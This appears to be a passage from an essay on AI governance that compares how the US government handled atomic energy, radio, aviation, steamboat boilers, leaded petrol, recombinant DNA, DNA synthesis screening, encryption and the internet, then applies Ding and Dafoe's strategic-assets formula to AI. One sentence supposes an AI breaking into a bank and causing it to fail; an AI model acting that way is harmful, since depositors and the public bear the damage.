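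Roosevelt wanted the United States to build a bomb so that Hitler would not be the only leader with one. An American bomb reduced the danger of a German monopoly but was itself dangerous. By 1945 Szilard, who had done much to get the government involved, feared what it would do with the weapon and was drafting a petition for the project's scientists to sign.

### A monopoly at home and a failed plan abroad

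On August 6, 1945, President Truman told the public about the atomic bomb and its use on Hiroshima. Congress then had to decide who would run the nuclear program in peacetime. A first bill, which Truman endorsed in October, would have given the armed forces a strong role and punished security breaches with up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Many of the project's scientists objected because they had tolerated military control of research during the war and did not want it to continue. Senator Brien McMahon wrote a replacement, which Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946.

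Under the act, a five-member civilian board, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over from the Army at the start of 1947 and held a government monopoly on atomic research and development. Congress argued mostly about whether soldiers or civilians should be in control. It hardly debated whether the government should have a monopoly, because the government already had one. The government had paid for the plants and hired firms such as DuPont to build them, so the act did not have to take a nuclear industry away from anyone.

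Private companies would make it harder for a government to take the same control over AI. In a study excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe note that states controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, while private firms do most AI development and will probably continue it whatever governments do. This slightly overstates the contrast for 1939 and 1940, when foundations paid for most fission research. But those foundations had no products to sell and no investors, so they were much easier to replace than an AI company would be.

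Congress also tried to keep the knowledge inside the country. The 1946 act restricted almost all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power. Rosenthal and Stern, in the same compilation, judge that this failed to stop the Soviet Union. Soviet spies had penetrated the program during the war, and the Soviet Union had plenty of capable scientists. The bombing of Hiroshima had also revealed the most important secret, that an atomic bomb works.

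In September 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant told the secretary of war that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, and that only international agreements could prevent an arms race. Roosevelt and Churchill had just rejected Bohr's proposal to share atomic knowledge more openly. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the bomb laboratory, largely shaped the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which proposed that a United Nations authority own the mines, refineries and reactors that produced bomb material and inspect the civilian plants that countries kept.

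Bernard Baruch, an adviser to presidents, presented a tougher version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He added penalties for violations and insisted that no country could use its veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as each part of the control system began working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and set up an international authority afterward, and it refused to give up its veto. Neither side changed its position in six months of debate. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on December 31, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

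The Baruch Plan is a difficult case for the stakes argument because so many of the conditions the argument relies on were present. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, people widely believed that any future major war would be atomic and would kill millions. They had just lived through a catastrophic war, and the scientists who knew most about the bomb were campaigning for international control. This was enough to make a radical plan official American policy, but not to persuade the Soviet Union to accept it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If they are right, greater fear of the bomb would not necessarily have helped, because fear gave both governments more reason to want an agreement but also more reason not to disarm first.

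The full domestic monopoly lasted eight years. In 1954 Congress replaced the 1946 act with one that let private companies build and own reactors under federal license, while the government kept ownership of the fuel. The government gave up part of its control to get a civilian nuclear industry, which the earlier act had not allowed.

### The Navy takes over radio

During the First World War, naval officers considered radio a serious danger in the wrong hands, because a shore station could pass messages to enemy ships or drown out the Navy's own signals. By 1902, one officer was already urging the government to regulate radio before private interests became too entrenched to allow it, according to United States Early Radio History. In 1912, Congress passed a radio law that let the president close or take over stations in time of war, public peril or disaster (Howeth 1963, *History of Communications-Electronics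 in the United States Navy*).

After war broke out in Europe in August 1914, President Wilson prohibited American stations from sending messages that would compromise the country's neutrality, and the Navy posted censors at some of them. The American Marconi company, a subsidiary of a British firm and by far the largest radio company in the country, disputed the Navy's right to do this. On September 2 a Marconi station in Massachusetts forwarded a British warship's request for supplies without showing it to the censor, and the Navy closed the station for almost four months. The Navy also took over two large stations that exchanged messages with Germany. People all over the country reported secret transmitters, but Howeth says that investigators found none.

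In December 1916 Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the Navy, asked Congress to buy every commercial radio station within two years. He made his best argument in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), a letter he marked "Do not send". He called radio "a natural Government monopoly" because signals travel in all directions and only so many messages can share an area before they interfere with one another. On the same day, March 30, 1917, he wrote in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress* that the power to seize stations once war had begun was not enough.

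Marconi, radio engineers and most amateur groups fought his bill. They argued that if the government both competed with private stations and regulated them, it would drive them out of business and discourage invention. The bill was still in committee when the United States entered the war.

On April 6, 1917, Wilson ordered the Navy to take over the radio stations it needed and allowed it to close all the others. *Executive Order No. 2585* (Office of the Historian, 1917) rests on the 1912 act, so he did not need the new law that Congress had failed to pass. The Navy had 55 stations of its own at the start of the year, and it took over 59 commercial ones. Private citizens could not legally keep even a working receiver. Officials had argued about peacetime control for months without result, but war and an existing statute gave them nearly complete control at once. The Commerce Department similarly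 used existing powers to impose export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026.

Daniels and his officers used the war to make the takeover permanent. They bought the shore stations and patents of one American company, partly because they believed that Marconi was after the patents. They also wanted the radio sets that Marconi leased to merchant ships, but Marconi refused to sell those unless the Navy bought its coastal stations too, and the Navy agreed. The sale closed on November 30, 1918, nineteen days after the war ended, according to Howeth. The New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918) reported that these purchases had raised the number of naval stations from 58 to 111 and left only 16 commercial shore stations that the Navy did not own.

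Congress then opposed Daniels. When he returned to the House committee in December 1918, one member accused him of spending public money on what the committee had declined to approve. Republicans, who favored private industry, had just won both chambers, and on January 16, 1919, the committee unanimously shelved the bill. Amateurs regained their operating rights that November, according to ARRL's *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I*. The government returned the remaining private stations on March 1, 1920, a little under three years after taking them.

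The Navy still got part of what it wanted. Besides the war, its officers had worried that Britain, which already dominated undersea cables, would come to dominate radio. In 1919 the British Marconi company offered General Electric more than $3 million for 24 of its best long-distance transmitters. Two naval officers persuaded General Electric's directors to refuse. General Electric then bought out the British holding in American Marconi and used the business to create the Radio Corporation of America in October 1919. The new company's charter allowed only American citizens to be directors and let foreigners vote no more than 20% of the stock. At the board's invitation, a naval officer attended its meetings to present the government's views, as Howeth recounts.

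The danger that justified seizing the stations ended with the war, and so did most of the state's control. The rivalry with Britain continued, but the Navy found that it could manage this well enough by persuading one large company, without owning anything. Control was easier because a few dozen shore stations and one dominant operator handled most of the traffic, and a single manufacturer made the most powerful transmitters.

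### Civil aviation asks for rules

Aviation companies, by contrast, wanted the government to regulate them. In the early 1920s no federal agency regulated civil aviation, and accidents involving barnstormers, pilots who toured the country performing stunts, alarmed the public. According to the FAA, the agency that now regulates American aviation, the industry wanted federal safety standards because it believed flying would not become a large business without them. President Coolidge appointed a board to study the matter, and after the board favored federal regulation, he signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926.

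Under the act, the secretary of commerce had to license pilots, certify that aircraft were fit to fly, and investigate accidents. He also had to promote air commerce, lay out airways, and build and run navigation aids along them, according to RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020). Three days after Coolidge signed the act, Western Air Express, which had been carrying mail under a government contract since April, became one of the first American airlines to fly passengers on a regular schedule. The act therefore came when there was hardly any passenger business to regulate, but more than 22 years after the Wright brothers first flew.

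An airline might have wanted federal regulation because it could inspect its own planes but could not stop a careless competitor from crashing and frightening everyone's passengers. Navigation beacons would help every pilot on a route, so no single company had much reason to pay for them. A federal agency could solve both problems, and its certificate would reassure passengers more than an airline's own promises.

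The industry also had reason to expect sympathetic regulators. William MacCracken, the first head of the new Aeronautics Branch, had helped draft the act and had been general counsel of an air transport company, according to the FAA's *William P MacCracken Jr*. His background could mean either that the industry got the rules it wanted or just that few other people in 1926 understood both flying and the law.

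No war or foreign threat forced Coolidge to sign the Air Commerce Act, and he was not enthusiastic about flying. In *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Downs notes that Coolidge was the last president never to have flown in an airplane and describes the law as a triumph of his philosophy of government. Coolidge wanted the government to do little, but he could sign the act comfortably because it helped a private industry grow and the industry had asked for it.

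An industry has this reason to invite regulation when accidents drive away its customers, but the reason is much weaker when customers can't see the danger or when the harm would fall mostly on other people. A frightened airline passenger can take the train. But if a stranger's AI breaks into a bank and the bank fails, the depositors may never have been customers of the company that built the AI.

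## When did states come late, hold back or fail?

Airlines wanted federal rules because accidents frightened their passengers. Steamboat owners had opposed regulation a century earlier, even though explosions frightened their passengers too, and Congress took decades to pass a law that worked. Besides acting late, states can fall short of what the stakes argument predicts by failing or by choosing not to try. The American government tried hard to keep strong encryption from spreading and failed, and it chose to leave the commercial internet to private firms.

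These cases show how long a government can know about a danger before it acts, and how much harm people may suffer in the meantime. Like the cases in which states took control, they can't show how often states act.

### Steamboat boilers

Boiler explosions killed thousands of people on American steamboats between 1816 and 1852, according to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a history of the laws that followed.

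Cities and US states responded first. In 1817 Philadelphia asked a panel of experts what to do and forwarded their recommendations to the state legislature, which ignored them. Alabama began requiring steamboat inspections in 1826. One estimate in Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* is that 41% of all steamboats built by then had sunk or been lost in some other way, though many of those had hit submerged trees. Five other western governments copied Alabama over the next decade. But the laws had almost no effect, because each covered only trips within its own government's borders, and a boat going from St. Louis to New Orleans crossed several of those borders.

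Congress was even slower to act, because steamboat owners objected, engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded, and many congressmen doubted that the Constitution let them interfere with private property. The Supreme Court weakened the constitutional objection in 1824, when it ruled in a dispute over New York steamboats that Congress could regulate navigation between US states. In the early 1830s the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study the explosions by bursting boilers on purpose.

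In 1838 the U.S. Congress told federal judges to appoint steamboat inspectors, who could have no financial interest in making engines or boilers. But they had to examine a boat only "when called upon for that purpose", and the act set no standard for a safe boiler. Stein (1992) calls the act's rules loosely worded in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*. Boilers kept exploding, and in the eight months before Congress acted again, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

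On August 30, 1852, the U.S. Congress passed an act that required passenger steamboats to meet safety rules before they could be licensed. Nine supervising inspectors ran a new federal service to enforce the rules. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) describes how the act also changed the engineers' profession and brought new safety devices aboard.

In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi assembled figures on explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers and tested statistically what had made boilers safer. The 1852 act sharply reduced explosions, at least at first, while the 1838 act did not. But relative to the distance passengers travelled, boilers had been getting steadily safer from the beginning. The paper suggests that federal research on boilers may have done more for safety than federal rules did.

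This history partly supports the view that states eventually control serious risks. Congress found a rule that worked, and later safety laws built on it. The research also counts as state action, and it began two decades before the effective law. But Congress could learn slowly because each explosion before 1852 killed at most a few hundred people and left the country able to try again. A government could not learn from repeated accidents in this way if the first serious AI accident were a catastrophe.

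### Leaded petrol

Lead was widely known to be poisonous when General Motors discovered in the early 1920s that a lead compound, tetraethyl lead, stopped car engines from knocking. In 1924, dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery went to hospital, and five died after convulsions. Africanews (2021) reports that staff called the place the "looney gas building". New York City banned the fuel, its makers suspended sales, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General, head of the federal health service, called a conference of scientists and company representatives.

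The refinery deaths showed that the concentrated lead compound could kill, and companies could protect their workers from it, but it was still unclear what small doses from exhaust would do to everyone else over decades. Some physicians warned that lead would slowly build up along busy streets. The companies replied that motorists needed the fuel and that nobody had shown it harmed the public. A federal committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers, and in January 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban. It also asked for further publicly funded research, since the effects might take longer to appear. Congress did not fund that research, and for about forty years the industry funded most studies of its own product. Until the 1970s almost all petrol sold in the world contained lead.

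The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its first rules on leaded petrol in 1973. One set reduced the amount of lead in petrol to protect health. Another required many stations to offer unleaded petrol, because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to install to reduce smog. So part of the reduction in lead was a side effect of smog policy. Between 1976 and 1980, as drivers bought less leaded petrol, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. That gave regulators much better evidence than the committee had in 1926, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

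Other countries took longer. Less than 20 years before sales ended worldwide, 117 countries still used leaded gasoline, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide*. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign against it in 2002. According to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*, most of Africa had stopped by 2006, and Algeria, the last country to stop, had planned to sell it until the end of 2021 but ran out in July.

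UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion every year. UNEP led the campaign to end it, so it has some reason to favor a large figure. But even if the true toll were a tenth of that estimate, leaded petrol would have killed many more people each year than steamboat boilers did in four decades.

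Officials in 1926 did not know how much harm small doses of lead did, which is the best excuse for the delay, since a state can hardly respond to stakes that nobody has measured. But the committee had identified the missing research, and the government could have funded it cheaply. The stakes argument depends on large harms getting attention because they are large. Lead, however, harmed nearly everyone a little at a time, and a person whose heart disease came partly from exhaust had no way to tell. AI might do some of its harm in the same way, for instance by gradually making people worse informed, although an attack on a power grid would be easier to notice.

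### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified microbe might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer in people. In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the RAND Corporation, reports that academic and industrial laboratories all observed the pause, though no law required it.

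In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide what to do next. Most were scientists, but lawyers, journalists and officials also took part, as did five Soviet delegates. They agreed that the research should continue with restrictions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines. The guidelines required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed more dangerous. For many experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

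The guidelines applied only to federally funded research. A university that broke them could lose its grants. Companies that took no federal money could ignore them, although most companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to everyone, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, new evidence suggested that the experiments were safer than people had feared, and none of the bills passed. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, did pass an ordinance covering all laboratories in the city.

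Congress may well have been right to hold back. No known epidemic has come from this research, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. National rules also came very quickly, two years after the first public alarm. If every government handled every technology this way, the stakes argument would look fairly strong.

But much of the credit belongs to the scientists, who raised the alarm, stopped their own work and drafted the principles before the government decided anything. They also depended heavily on federal grants, so NIH could influence almost the whole field by attaching conditions to them, whereas the leading AI companies get most of their money from other sources.

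Scientific norms worked less well for CRISPR, a precise gene-editing tool. Scientists called for a pause on editing human embryos that would grow into people, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes. Vermeer notes that the scientist broke the rules of two Chinese ministries and that other researchers knew about the work but did not stop it. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The sentence may discourage others, but it came after the children were born.

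### Orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory can now order DNA from a company by sending it a genetic sequence. *Screening* means checking who the customer is and comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins before filling the order. DNA makers are a *chokepoint*, a scarce facility or supplier through which others can control a technology, because anyone who designs a virus on a computer still needs physical DNA to make it.

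The danger became public in 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from chemicals. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces what followed. Private groups wrote software to screen DNA orders in the mid-2000s, and DNA sellers formed consortia to use it. The government's first guidance, in 2010, was voluntary. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made screening a condition of federal research money, and the White House issued a framework for this in April 2024. President Trump cancelled the framework in May 2025 and promised a replacement.

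Trump's replacement policy on DNA screening came on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after his own deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that laboratories receiving federal life-science funding must buy their DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of at least 50 *nucleotides*, the letters of the genetic code, with software that a federal agency has verified. They must also verify customers and report suspicious orders. A laboratory that breaks the rules may lose federal funding for up to five years.

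The government acted through federal grants, as it did in 1976, and again left out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, who can still buy from anyone. Two bills would make screening compulsory for suppliers, regardless of who their customers are. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes the Senate version, introduced in January 2026. A House version followed in August. Neither had become law by mid-November.

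It is surprising that this law has been difficult to pass. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA makers signed an open letter in June asking for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers that screen also have a commercial reason to want the law, since they compete with suppliers that save money by not screening. The Senate bill has sponsors from both parties. There is hardly any visible organized opposition, so the most likely explanation is that Congress was occupied with other business.

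The new policy also has technical gaps. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomes it but points out that an attacker could order many pieces of DNA shorter than 50 letters from different companies and join them (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that the rules for new benchtop machines don't cover the ones laboratories already own. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio considers the policy a big step, but warns in its own account, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), that screening only gene-length orders isn't enough because of new ways to assemble genes from short pieces.

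American rules apply only in America, and about a third of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. A customer turned away in one country might therefore try another. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, because foreign firms that want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty.

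In the government's defense, nobody is so far known to have caused an epidemic with synthetic DNA, many large suppliers screened voluntarily, and the rules have arrived before a disaster. But voluntary screening leaves an attacker free to look for a supplier that doesn't screen. It also took 24 years to go from a synthetic virus to a policy that covers only part of the market, even though screening costs little and the regulated industry has requested it.

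### Encryption

The American government cared a great deal about encryption and acted very early. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Before the 1970s, almost all of its serious users were governments. Then businesses began sending valuable data between computers, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate secretly without first meeting to share a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that it would no longer be able to read them.

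Vermeer describes how the NSA first tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. It then warned an engineering society that a symposium on cryptography would break existing rules on exporting weapons. Newspapers portrayed this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency tried talking to the academics instead. They agreed that some security review of research was legitimate but should have limits, and the arrangement held for a while.

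Over the next two decades the law treated encryption products as munitions. Companies generally could not export strong ones unless the authorities could get a copy of the key. By the 1990s a common limit for exports was a 40-bit key, a string of 40 ones and zeros. There are 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, such keys, and in 1995 a French student found the right one in eight days by trying them on borrowed computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a 128-bit key would have taken 2<sup>88</sup> times as long to find, far longer than the age of the universe. The rules therefore made exported products much less secure.

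In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. Using it was voluntary. Civil liberties groups objected, foreigners had little reason to buy a telephone that the U.S. government could tap, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how users could keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. The government was almost the only customer, and the project ended within a few years.

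Strong encryption spread as software. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters later published the program's code as a printed book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it back into computers.

In 1996 the National Academies concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Banks and online shops needed it, software companies complained of losing sales to foreign competitors, and some courts held that the Constitution protected computer code as speech. In January 2000 the US government lifted most of its export restrictions on commercial cryptography products.

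Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, and the NSA may have gained years of readable messages. But determined users could get strong encryption anyway, and they were probably the ones the agency worried about most. The controls also slowed the use of good encryption inside the United States and led engineers to build weak "export-grade" settings into common standards. Security researchers were still finding dangerous leftovers in those standards more than a decade after the rules ended.

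The government had the laws, the money, the experts and twenty years, and it still could not control something that anyone could copy almost for free. This counts against the stakes argument's premise about means. Giving up in 2000 may still have been the right decision, since a state that weighs commerce and privacy against surveillance and then changes its mind is doing what it should.

A trained AI model is also a file that people can copy. If a company has published one, a government that wants it back is in much the same position as the NSA was with PGP. Training a new frontier model, however, takes huge numbers of specialized chips in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Vermeer finds that governments control physical things, such as the materials for nuclear weapons, much more easily than information. The history of encryption is therefore a better guide to models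 that have already spread than to those that companies have yet to train.

### The commercial internet

The same administration that proposed the Clipper chip took almost the opposite approach to the internet. The Defense Department had paid for the early research, and the National Science Foundation had run the main American network in the 1980s. In 1995 the foundation stopped funding that network and handed its infrastructure to private companies. On July 1, 1997, the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. Under the framework, governments were to avoid undue restrictions and keep any necessary rules simple.

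Officials held back from regulating the internet because they expected it to transform trade and feared that heavy regulation would stifle it. The high stakes were their reason to stay out, the opposite of what the stakes argument implies.

They also knew about some of the dangers. In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, had disabled thousands of computers, a good part of the internet at the time. Congress responded to particular problems as they arose. In 1998, for example, it passed a law to protect the personal data of children under 13. But the private bodies that wrote the internet's technical standards kept a great deal of freedom. One of them, the Internet Engineering Task Force, later refused an American request to change its protocols to make it easier for officials to lawfully intercept messages.

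Many people think the state assessed the early internet's risks, found them small, and was right to let the private sector lead. Vermeer suggests that the early internet may be a best case for governance led by the private sector, with the government as funder and first customer. The network grew quickly, and American companies came to dominate it.

Vermeer connects the case to the *Collingridge dilemma*, named after David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology. A new technology is easy to change, but its harms are hard to foresee. By the time they are plain, too many people depend on the technology for it to be changed easily. For example, a different design for the internet's address system might have made censorship harder, but few people were thinking about censorship while the design could still be changed. It is hard to know whether governments that intervened early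 would have fixed such flaws or added worse ones.

The internet case supports light rules only where the early risks are modest. People had warned for decades that AI might be dangerous before it became a large industry, but when the internet began, almost no one expected it to threaten human safety. An official who wants to treat AI like the internet of 1997 needs a separate argument that the warnings are wrong.

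### How long the rules took

The length of a delay depends on the starting date. Physicians knew that lead was poisonous long before anyone put it in petrol, but a count more generous to governments might start only when researchers had good measurements of the harm from exhaust. The table measures each delay from the year when a danger specific to the technology became public to the first national rule with any legal force, including conditions on federal money. Encryption has no delay to measure, because the export laws already existed.

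States did not act sooner where the harm was greater. Leaded petrol probably did the most damage by far, and it took the longest to get a national rule. Recombinant DNA got rules in two years and has no known victims, though the rules may be why. Officials may respond to the harm people fear rather than the harm that later occurs, and an escaped cancer microbe is a much more frightening idea than exhaust. If so, a state's response depends on how a danger looks, and two dangers of the same size can look very different.

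| Technology (United States) | Danger public | First binding national rule | Delay | Harm in between | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1816 | 1838, weak; 1852, effective | 22 years; 36 to the effective act | Thousands of deaths by 1852 | Tried late |
| Leaded petrol | 1924 | 1973; sales ended worldwide in 2021 | 49 years; 97 to the worldwide end | Probably millions of early deaths worldwide | Tried late |
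| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | 1976, for federally funded work only | 2 years | None known | Acted quickly, but Congress passed no general law |
| Synthetic DNA orders | 2002 | 2024, for federally funded work only; withdrawn in 2025 and replaced in 2026 | 22 years; 25 until the replacement takes full effect | No known epidemic | Tried late, and still covers only part of the market |
| Encryption | Mid-1970s | Export laws already in force | None | Lost sales and weaker security, caused by the controls | Tried and failed |
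| Commercial internet | 1988 | 1998, for children's data only | 10 years to a narrow rule | No agreed figure | Mostly chose not to try |

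## If size does not decide it, what makes a state step in?

If the size of the harm decided how fast governments act, the United States would have regulated leaded petrol long before recombinant DNA. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, argue that importance is only one of three things that should make national leaders treat a technology or material as *strategic*. By this they mean that the country needs attention from the top of government to hold its own against rivals. They multiply the three together:

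strategic level = importance × externality × rivalry between nations

- *Importance* is how useful the asset is to the economy or the armed forces. Freight transport, for example, adds more to growth than high-end fashion does.
- An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. A company that does basic research pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, so it does less research than the country would want. Military services can have the same problem, since a navy may ignore what its work could do for the air force.
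- *Rivalry between nations* is how far the externality helps or hurts one country relative to its rivals. A railway mostly benefits the country it crosses, while an advance in basic medicine soon benefits everyone. (Ding and Dafoe call this factor "nationalization", but it has nothing to do with a state taking over companies.)

The three factors are multiplied because an asset needs all of them to be strategic. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so there is no externality for leaders to worry about. A new way of brewing beer might be very hard for foreigners to copy, but the beer industry is too small to change the balance of power.

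A more important asset can therefore be less strategic. Suppose, using invented scores from 0 to 1, that a medical discovery scores 0.95 for importance and 0.8 for externality, but only 0.1 for rivalry because every country would soon have it. Its strategic level is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.076. A better aircraft engine scores 0.6 for importance and 0.8 for each of the others, so its level is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384, about five times as high. Raising the discovery's importance to the maximum of 1 would only bring its level to 0.08, so higher stakes alone cannot close the gap.

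Ding and Dafoe describe three forms of externality. A *cumulative* externality arises when whoever starts early becomes hard to catch. Aircraft engines are their main example. Chinese defense firms lagged behind the leading makers despite government support, because engine research is expensive and much of the skill comes from having built earlier engines. Private investors tend to put too little money into such industries because the returns are distant and risky.

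An *infrastructure* externality is a benefit that spreads through a whole economy or military. Railroads let American workers move, factories sell to distant customers and food travel to cities, but the railroad companies captured only part of that value. The wider benefit can be lost when nobody looks after it, as happened with German radar. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but told the air force nothing. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected British bombers approaching, but no fighters took off to meet them.

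A *dependency* externality arises when a country relies on a few suppliers that an enemy could cut off. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. During the war, a British blockade stopped the shipments. A factory that buys from the cheapest foreign supplier has little reason to consider how a blockade would affect the army.

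An asset can have several of these externalities, and they can conflict. When Winston Churchill considered converting the British navy from coal to oil, he had to weigh faster ships with a longer range against relying on imported oil when Britain had plenty of coal.

### What officials treat as strategic

Ding and Dafoe set out when leaders should treat something as strategic. Their study of American worries about Japan in the 1980s shows how far leaders can depart from that standard. In 1986 the United States got Japan and other countries to limit their exports of machine tools. The limits covered ordinary machines that many countries made, and they held back new suppliers in Europe that were making America less dependent on Japan. Meanwhile, the armed forces had not noticed that a single clothing company, Avtex, made all the rayon fiber that their missiles and rockets needed. Officials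 found out when Avtex announced in November 1988 that it was closing, and they negotiated a deal to keep it open.

In those years officials, academics and industry groups published dozens of lists of critical technologies. One federal panel, set up in 1990, gave no criteria for what was critical and left the choice to its 13 members. Most of the lists ranked technologies by importance. This partly supports the stakes argument, because officials did notice which technologies were important. But they mostly responded by listing them, and Wagner and Popper, whose review Ding and Dafoe cite, concluded that the lists had little formal effect on federal technology policy.

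The theory is also about national advantage. Something that benefits every country equally scores zero for rivalry, however much good it does. Ding and Dafoe accept that a government may still have good reason to pay for it, but they don't call it strategic.

### Dangers that every country shares

Governments have acted against dangers that threatened all countries equally, which they would have neglected if leaders had thought only in these terms. One example is the loss of ozone, which Ding and Dafoe score as important and as having an externality, but with no rivalry between nations. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the gases, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty.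 During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox.

Both problems were cheap to solve. A small number of companies made the gases and could develop substitutes, and countries could stop vaccinating their own people once smallpox was gone. Climate change also threatens everyone, but cutting emissions costs much more, and each country benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it makes its own. *Tragedy of the Climate Commons* (Sekeris, 2015) blames this incentive to rely on others, rather than irrational leaders, for the modest goals of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the breakdown of talks in Copenhagen in 2009.

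States act on shared dangers, at least when acting requires little of them and nobody gains much by refusing to join in. They will commit far more to gain an advantage over a rival, as the United States did to build the atomic bomb.

Rivals can also cooperate when both would lose from a third country getting a weapon. The Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan, but in 1968 it and the United States signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues, in work that Hatz reviews, think this became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. They doubt the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI without first sharing some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

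### The formula applied to AI

Ding and Dafoe found all three externalities in AI, and they considered infrastructure the most important. AI could improve a wide range of industries, as electricity did, but the benefits would be so spread out and so slow to arrive that investors could not capture most of them. They therefore expected a role for long-term government funding. (Private companies have since paid for most frontier AI, so this argument now looks weaker for building models than for putting them to use.)

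The cumulative externality varies with the application. A company with many users collects more data, which improves its models and attracts more users. An army would struggle to keep a long lead in image recognition, which builds on published research, but could more easily keep one in complicated autonomous weapons.

Officials paid the most attention to dependency, especially on computer chips. American firms had about half the world market for the machines that make chips, so refusing to sell those machines to China could slow Chinese AI. But European and Japanese firms might take over the lost sales and grow stronger.

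Nearly all of this gives a state reasons to want more AI, or to want a rival to have less. How it affects the governance of AI risk depends on the kind of work. Protecting a model from foreign spies scores high for rivalry and also reduces the risk of misuse, so a state that thinks only about its rivals would do it anyway. A method for keeping powerful AI under human control could be just as important, but it would score low if its inventors published it, because every country would benefit.

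A country that fears an accident in a rival's laboratory should want the rival to have the best safety methods. The United States shared some nuclear safety knowledge with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia and China. In a 2024 study that Hatz discusses, Ding found that such help requires a lot of trust when the technology is complex, because each side risks revealing its secrets. Governments may therefore find it hardest to share safety methods with the countries whose accidents they fear most. Rivalry draws states into AI, but in his handbook chapter Dafoe ranks security competition between great powers among the hardest things to govern and warns that it can itself create extreme risks.

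### Why the largest catastrophes can get less attention

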